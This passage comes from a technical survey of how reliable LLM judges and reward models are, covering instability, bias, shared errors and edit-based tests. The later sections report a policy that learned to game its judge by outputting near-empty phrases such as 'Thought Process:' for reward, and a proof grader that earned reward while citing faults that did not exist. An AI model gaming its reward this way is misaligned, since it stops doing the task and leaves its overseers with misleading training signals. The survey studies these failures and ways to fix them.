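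At temperature 0, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the serving system. But the main experiment shuffled the order of the answers between calls, and if the temperature test did too, position bias could also be a cause. Verdicts on one question still split evenly at temperature 0, as they would if the judge always picked the first answer and the order was shuffled.

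*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order and the judges' versions fixed, and ran four judges ten times at temperature 0. The judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 9.7% on another. These rates aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because they measure disagreement between two runs rather than the share of verdicts against the majority. If a judge's verdicts on an item split 80 to 20, 20% are against the majority, but two runs disagree 32% of the time.

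Most of the noise in individual verdicts disappeared from the overall rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the verdict changed between runs at least once for 12.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, but no model switched between beating the reference overall and losing to it in any run. A ranking averages hundreds of verdicts per model, while a training pair often has only one, so the rate at which single verdicts change is the better guide to noise in training labels.

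Ayyagari suspects that temperature-0 judges vary because servers process many requests together. The mix of requests changes how numbers are rounded, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* by running a model on their own server with software designed to prevent the effect. The software reduced disagreement when traffic was light, but heavy traffic raised it 8.4-fold, back to the level of commercial services. Their task was close to a worst case because the judge had to put ten almost equally good candidates in exact order.

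*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that switching off random sampling made a judge give the same item the same rating every time, but also reduced its agreement with people.

Voting over repeated calls avoids that problem, but the calls tend to share errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) drew repeated votes from single judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. By the earlier formula for effective votes, five votes with a correlation of 0.94 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

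Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar pattern when 12 judges graded 2,377 student essays. A judge's scores met the study's standard for reproducibility with only one or two gradings per essay. But on three of the four English essay sets, averaging repeated gradings still left the scores less accurate than a second trained human's.

### The same verdict for different reasons

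A stable verdict can also rest on unstable reasoning. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check whether texts written for human resources departments followed their instructions, such as staying under 200 words. The judges answered yes or no and gave a justification. Shergadwala then grouped the justifications by meaning or, for counting tasks, by the number they contained. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but on counting tasks as few as 19% of the justifications contained the most common number.

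For example, a judge might count 155 words in one run and 170 in the next, and answer "yes" both times because both numbers are below the 200-word limit. The same judge would presumably become unreliable on texts close to 200 words. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which can count exactly.

Kappa can be misleading when one label dominates. If two runs each say "yes" 95% of the time, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. For this reason, Shergadwala relied mainly on raw agreement and on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. A low kappa on such data may reflect a lack of variety in the items more than an erratic judge.

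### Rewording the instructions

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the questions. The first prompt asked for "an impartial judge", and the second asked for a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). This count probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the added steps could change how the judges reasoned and some majorities were already narrow.

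Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading rubrics and checked whether this changed how the judges ranked by harshness. On the Portuguese essays, the order of the 11 judges hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.) On the English essays, tau was 0.56, which means that about one in five pairs of judges swapped order. The effect of rewording can therefore depend on the setting, even for the same judges. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their results don't show how rewording would have affected their judges.

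A developer might respond by writing a clearer rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this idea with six versions of a rubric and 129,770 requests to judges.

The 2026 paper found that clearer wording increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly measures a judge's stability across prompt changes separately from its agreement with people.

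### Circles and prediction sets

Circular preferences suggest that a judge has made a mistake or is picking winners among answers about equally good. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such circles with four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Each judge compared every pair among eight summaries of a document, for 30 documents. When they judged the summaries' coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a circle, compared with 25% for random verdicts. However, across all four criteria in the study, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circle.

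The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because eight summaries make 56 triples, which gives each document many chances to contain a circle. If Llama's circles were scattered independently over the triples at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would contain one, and for coherence, 33% did. Mistral Small 3.1's circles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, independent scattering would put a circle in about 90% of documents, but only half had one, and in the worst document 30% of triples were circular.

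Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the circles, but this did not consistently bring the rankings closer to people's. A circle shows that something is wrong but not which verdict to change. Also, a judge that always preferred the longer summary would produce no circles.

Their other method, conformal prediction, turns a judge's score into a range that should contain the human score. It first measures how far the judge's scores are from human scores on a set of items. If the judge was within one point on at least 90% of those items (with a small adjustment for sample size), a new score of 4 out of 5 becomes the set {3, 4, 5}. The sets contained the human score at least as often as intended. For relevance, they held about three of the five possible scores on average, but for fluency and factual consistency they usually held nearly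 all five, so they gave almost no information about the summary.

Gupta and Kumar propose using the size of the set of possible scores to decide which individual verdicts to trust. But the method applies the same margin to every item for a given judge and criterion, so the size varies only because the scale ends at 1 and 5. With a margin of one point, a score of 3 gives a set of three values and a score of 5 gives a set of two, however difficult the document was. The reported correlation between set size and error is 0.58 across all judges and criteria, but within single criteria it ranges from about zero to 0.34. The sets are more useful for comparing criteria than for picking out bad verdicts.

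### Changing the judge's version

In Sunkavalli's study, all five upgrades from one model version to another changed how harshly the judge graded, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed judges between two year groups could mistake a shift that large for a sharp decline in its students' writing. A shift that is the same for every essay would do little harm in training that only compares answers. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five upgrades, but Sunkavalli measured it with a form of kappa that a constant shift can lower, so this doesn't prove that the judge ranked the essays differently.

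Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked some models in a different order. The two versions disagreed about which model was better in roughly 5 of 45 pairs, while two runs of the same version disagreed in about two. Upgrading a judge also may not make it more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Among the Qwen3 judges, accuracy clearly improved only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the four datasets.

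Random variation in a model's verdicts can be mistaken for drift. In Zhu and Zhang's follow-up test, identical requests had an agreement of 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days. Someone who compared verdicts only across days might have concluded that the model had changed, even though verdicts from the same day differed almost as much.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, which helps to separate changes in the judge from changes in what it judges. Since neither the items nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 such essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" differently, to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have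 changed. The fixed items would not reveal that problem, so a developer also needs human labels on new cases from time to time.

### Which checks to run before relying on a judge

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum of five checks:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, alongside raw agreement.
2. Present each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the server can't simply return a stored answer.
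4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fourth check matters because a judge's ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. However, the list doesn't include rewording the prompt, and its cut-off for position bias would miss MiniMax M2.7, whose many flips largely cancel out. Reporting the flip rate as well would reveal them.

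Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why reliability coefficients from educational testing are a poor substitute for checks against benchmarks. Developers may be tempted to use them when they have no gold labels, which benchmark checks need. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent, giving usable verdicts for 180 answers. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a test separate strong answers from weak ones.

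KR-20 came to 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels. A perfect judge would match the gold labels and get almost the same score, so 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability. The coefficient depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the gold labels too, to see what a perfect judge would score.

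Comparing this judge's verdicts with the gold labels showed much more about it than the coefficient did. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors made answers look better than they were. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

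## Whether stable answers are more often correct

Several studies have measured stability and correctness on the same labelled questions to find how often a model's stable answers are right. The oldest measure of stability they use comes from self-consistency, a method for improving answers that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It samples several solutions to one question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. If ten solutions end in 18 seven times, in 26 twice and in 9 once, the method returns 18. The idea is that different lines of correct reasoning should lead to the same answer, while mistakes should lead to a variety of answers.

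The same votes also provide a confidence score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes how developers now use the winning answer's share of the votes (0.7 here) to decide when to trust an answer, when to pay for a stronger model and when to abstain. A variant uses the share of answer pairs that match. Ten samples make 45 pairs, of which 22 match here, so the score is 0.49.

### Measuring a confidence score with AUROC

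A confidence score is useful if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right:

| Answers | Share of votes for each |
|---|---|
| Six correct | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 |
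| Four wrong | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |

There are 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with each tie counted as half. Two correct answers tie with the wrong answer at 1.0, which adds 1. Four score higher than the wrong answer at 0.7, which adds 4. Five score higher than the one at 0.5 and another ties with it, which adds 5.5. All six score higher than the one at 0.4, which adds 6. The total is 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5/24, or 0.69. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

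AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. If each wrong answer in the table appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.69, but only 2 of the 12 unanimous answers would be right, instead of 2 of 3. The AUROC can therefore be fairly good even when many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

### Adding a sentence that shouldn't matter

Resampling leaves the prompt unchanged, so a mistake that the prompt reliably triggers will appear in every sample. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether a change of context would expose more errors. Their method, cross-contextual consistency or C3, has four steps:

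1. Sample 30 answers to the original question.
2. Have GPT-4.1 write short sentences on the same topic that neither support nor contradict any answer, and remove near-duplicates. For a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, one such sentence was "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."
3. Put these sentences in front of the question and sample 30 more answers.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two sets.

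For short answers, and leaving aside a small correction for sample size, the score is

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

where p_a and q_a are answer a's shares without and with the added sentences. If a split of 80 to 20 becomes 50 to 50, C3 is 0.91. If the model switches entirely from one answer to another, C3 is 0.

Oddly, the formula gives a score of 1 to a model that guesses evenly among four options in both contexts, because its guesses have the same distribution each time. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, the share of answer pairs, one from each context, that match. This would give the same model 0.25. The two versions performed about equally well on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that most of the models usually got wrong. C3's scores there were also within about 0.17 of accuracy on average, which is hard to get from the printed formula unless most answers changed with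 the context, so the code may have computed something slightly different.

The study covered 26 models, but 10 answered only the statistics questions. The table gives average AUROCs for the 16 models that took all six benchmarks. An item counted as correct if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts.

| Benchmark | Resampling | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
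| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.823 |

Stable answers were more often correct on every benchmark. On average, C3 beat plain resampling on each benchmark, though it needs a second set of samples. The margin was sometimes small, and resampling did better for 5 of the 16 models on SimpleQA, including GPT-4.1. Replacing the on-topic sentences with random web text on SimpleQA lowered C3's AUROC to 0.801, barely above resampling. On-topic sentences from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, worked as well as GPT-4.1's.

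C3 was weakest on statistics, where 11 of the 16 models had AUROCs below 0.6. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which models gave wrong answers that hardly changed with the context. They suspect that these answers come from common misconceptions, which an irrelevant sentence would not correct.

### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeated the same wrong answer when resampled. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples, and called it a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger versions of the 2024 models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller versions, or slightly more. Checks that rely on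 repetition may therefore miss a larger proportion of errors as models grow.

Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The drop is partly due to the test's design, which selected wrong answers with no variation. Some correct answers vary, so they look less certain than these errors, and the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

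A detector that doesn't compare repeated answers is a fairer test of how hard self-consistent errors are to detect. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.86–0.96 on errors that varied between answers, but 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding the activity of a second model as it read the same answer raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The second model could help because it often didn't share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B.

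### Errors that different models share

The 9.6% seems to conflict with the results of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

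However, these percentages leave out every question that either model got right. If a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same option on 60% of those, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, and their models wrote free-form answers, which can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers.

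More accurate models make more similar errors. In a regression by Kim and colleagues on the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes into account the probabilities models give to each option.

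Some of this similarity could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models would both give the right answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong. Models can also agree on a larger proportion of their errors while sharing fewer errors in total. Suppose two weaker models are both wrong on 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, while two stronger models are both wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those. The weaker pair shares an error on 15% of questions and the stronger pair on about 7%. The stronger pair's agreement is more trustworthy overall, even though disagreement reveals a smaller proportion of the questions both models get wrong.

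A judge working without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself and to reject a correct one that it would have missed. In a test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against a key, with 51% right to the smaller Qwen's 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The average correlation was 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. A policy trained on such a judge's scores could be rewarded for errors it shares with the judge.

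### Why a mixed panel helps less than expected

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by combining judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what this achieves with 15 open-weight models that assessed the same true and false claims. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept it with probability

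p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, and found an average correlation between models of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with one that accepts 10% of false claims reduces that share to 6.3%.

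The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. With that classifier, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another classifier, mixing families made the result slightly worse, raising the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

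Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that judges share, even without labels. If a judge accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", one of its verdicts must be wrong, and if two judges do this, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their verdicts are as consistent as correct ones, so no contradiction reveals the error. In written verdicts, corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

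The votes of Kohli's nine judges were correlated, and together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. The two most correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies. Asking all nine to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need gold labels to know which judge was best.

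Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. *Unanimously Bullish* made this point for three voters, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured the effect in 15 frontier models. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These two results confirm that models from different developers still share many errors, but they don't test whether models share more errors as they improve.

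### What low and high agreement are worth

When a question has one right answer, low agreement limits how accurate a single sample can be. The right answer can't appear more often than the most common answer, so if the most common answer appears in half of the samples, at most half of them are right. A label from one call is therefore doubtful whenever repeated calls disagree. However, high agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

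Ding tested whether the majority answer is more often correct when a larger share of a model's samples agree on it, using three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Students in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total, on graduate-level science questions with four options (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME). The rank correlation between the majority's share and correctness was positive in all 12 conditions, but only 0.20 to 0.59.

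The next table compares error rates when agreement is high and when it is low. High agreement means at least 80% of votes for one answer for the GPT-4.1 models on the science questions, and a unanimous verdict for Kohli's panel. The last column for the GPT-4.1 models is calculated from Ding's overall accuracies.

| Voters | Questions with high agreement | Majority wrong, high agreement | Majority wrong, other questions |
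|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |
| Kohli's nine judges | 32% | 9% | 37% |

In every row, at least 37% of the majority answers with low agreement were wrong, so low agreement was a useful warning. The error rate after high agreement ranged from 9% to 50%, so an 80% vote was hard to interpret without knowledge of the model and the task. The largest GPT-4.1 reached high agreement most often but was no more accurate overall than the mini version. On 28% of the science questions, it gave a confident wrong answer to every student who tried the question, though on average only two or three students tried each one. Those errors persisted across different prompts and fresh samples.

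However, this warning also flags many correct labels. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority was still right on about 430 of them. A developer who kept only the unanimous items would discard those 430 correct labels to remove about 250 wrong ones. Unanimity was also quite informative in this case, since the error rate was 28% overall but 9% on the unanimous items.

Filtering out low-agreement items leaves the wrong labels that have the most votes. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found that training on a model's majority answers helped most where the majority answer was right but the model was unsure, and did harm where the model was confidently wrong. The votes alone don't show how common the harmful cases are, but a developer can estimate this by getting gold labels for a random sample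 of high-agreement items. 100 labels would be plenty to tell an error rate of 9% from one of 48%.

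## Tests for judgements that ignore or invent what is in the input

A developer can also look for confident errors by altering the input, as with the two prompts that differ only in where the flowerpot stands. The developer doesn't need a gold label for either prompt, but must know whether the edit should change the verdict. Repeating a call, swapping the order of two answers and rewording the instructions only test whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict, so a judge whose verdict doesn't depend on the flowerpot's position could pass all three.

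### Deciding which edits should matter

A model that decides which edits are relevant may have the same blind spots as the judge being tested. Chen and colleagues therefore used models from one family to write the edits, models from a second family to check them, and judges from neither. Three people then compared the two versions of each claim, without knowing which was the edit, and decided whether one went further beyond the evidence. The seven judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of relevant edits.

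Human annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to be relevant. Without this check, the test would have penalised judges for correctly ignoring the other 42. Some supposedly irrelevant edits also turned out to matter. The model that padded sentences used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. A filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about added detail, so Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence. Their results therefore don't show whether judgements stay the same when an answer only gets longer.

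The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts after some of the remaining edits.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a stated condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
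| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more or less formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges were better at detecting increases in a claim's scope than increases in its certainty, though for one of them the difference was negligible. If such a judge rewarded a policy for staying within the evidence, deleting a hedge would usually not lower the policy's reward.

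Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness because surface features of the text partly predict their labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length and punctuation, and these picked the answer that people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with some of the labels without assessing what they are meant to measure. This is harder with pairs that differ by one small edit.

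### Scoring a solution without its question

A judge of mathematical solutions should need to see the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models from 2024 that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They had a policy write several solutions to each question and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection with part of the reward model's input missing or replaced. The table shows the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for two combinations of policy and reward model.

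| Input to the reward model | Qwen policy, best of 16 | Llama policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question, first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

When the question was left out, selection kept 1.7 of the 2.1 points it had gained for the Qwen policy and 7.4 of the 10.4 points for the Llama policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent and don't check it against the problem.

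The bottom row suggests that this claim is too strong. Giving the reward models the wrong question removed all of the gain for the Llama policy and about half for the Qwen policy. If the models had ignored the question, a wrong one would have done no more harm than a missing one. Changing the numbers in a question also moved the scores more than removing the question did. A good judge's scores should behave roughly this way, since new numbers usually make an old solution wrong. But Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change, so a score that wrongly rose would count as much as one that correctly fell by the same amount.

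A more modest reading is that a written solution usually repeats enough of the question for a reward model to check the steps, but the model can't tell from the solution alone whether they answer the question. Suppose a question asks how many apples remain when someone eats 3 out of 12, and a solution adds 3 to 12 and gets 15. The arithmetic is correct, so the model would need the question to find the mistake. Xu and colleagues used the scores to select answers, not to train a policy, so the claim that training would produce more solutions of this type is an inference.

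### Accepting an answer with no content

Near-empty answers are an extreme version of the test because removing the whole solution should always make a correct answer incorrect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run went wrong. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from a set of 30,000. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

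During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhao and colleagues then gave it 5,000 new questions, and 94% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs as correct.

A policy would do this because it earns more reward. If a policy solves 40% of the questions and the judge grades it accurately, its average reward is 0.4. An opening phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average, so training makes the phrase more likely, and the reward rises while the policy stops answering questions.

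Zhao and colleagues then tested judges with ten near-empty answers, including a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution" in several languages. All the judges had the reference answer. The next table shows how often the judges accepted these answers on five benchmarks, along with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test with ordinary answers.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one benchmark | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
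|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates may not apply to current models. The comparison between columns will stay useful for longer. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty ones. A benchmark of genuine attempts contains few empty answers, but a policy in training will produce them if they earn a reward.

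Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and largely ignore the answer they are supposed to grade. They tested this by removing the question, so that the judge couldn't solve it. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. The explanation may therefore be right for arithmetic, but there must be another cause as well. Removing the question isn't a general remedy either, because a judge may need it to recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

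Training the judge worked better. An existing judge, built by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers, accepted 1.1% of the near-empty answers on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues repeated that training with 20,000 extra examples. Each was the first sentence of a model's solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", labelled "no". The average fell to 0.1% and the worst case to 2.9%, while accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 94%. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the extra examples, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. But the test used fixed phrases, and a policy under training would keep producing new ones.

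### A proof grader that cites faults that aren't there

Some judges invent things that aren't in the input. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI agent's hallucinated actions, which rest on invented or misread input, from actions that are wrong for some other reason, such as bad planning. By the same distinction, a grader is hallucinating if it complains about a division by zero in a proof with no division, even if its score happens to be right. A grader can also give a proof the wrong score without hallucinating, for example because it doesn't know a theorem.

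Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this can happen when a grader learns from scores alone. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wanted a model that could write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where no final number shows whether the work is right. It first trained a grader to list a proof's faults and then give a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale. Apart from a check on the format of the response, the grader's reward was

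reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. The grader misses this, reports a division by zero that isn't in the proof, and also gives 0.5. The difference between the scores is zero, so the grader gets the full reward of 1. The reward formula doesn't depend on whether the reported fault exists. If the model that writes proofs used the grader's list of faults to revise this one, it would try to repair a correct step and leave out the missing case.

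To fix this, mathematicians also scored the grader's analyses, checking whether each fault it cited was real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's quality score. In the example, a quality score of 0 reduces the reward from 1 to 0, even though the first grader scored the proof correctly.

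On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Checking only the scores would have missed the improvement. However, the second grader, which measured this gain, had also supplied part of the reward during training, so some of the increase could come from the first grader learning what the second one accepts.

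### How repeated gradings replaced the mathematicians

As the proofs got harder, labelling them by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work with a procedure that differs from a majority vote:

1. The grader analyses the proof several times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
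3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a valid fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

The automated procedure doesn't take a majority vote because subtle faults are easy to miss. Suppose each analysis has a one in five chance of finding a real fault, independently of the others. With 16 analyses, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds it, but less than a 1% chance that most of them do, so a majority vote would almost always pass the proof. If one valid analysis is enough, the procedure would usually catch the fault, provided that the second grader recognises it. The second grader's job is easier, because confirming a reported fault takes less work than finding it.

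The calculation fails if the grader can never detect a certain type of error. Neither 16 nor 1,600 analyses will find it, so the flawed proof gets a label of 1. The next round of training then teaches the grader that such proofs are correct. If both graders make the same mistake, a correct proof can be labelled as flawed, because the second grader would confirm a fault that doesn't exist.

Automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks. The final system's results also support the approach. The system revised its proofs until one passed all 64 gradings or it ran out of attempts, and mathematicians then marked the best proof for each problem. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and its proofs for all the problems it fully solved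 had passed all 64 gradings. Unanimous passes were a good sign of a correct proof here, but the grader had learned from experts' scores and had to justify its complaints.

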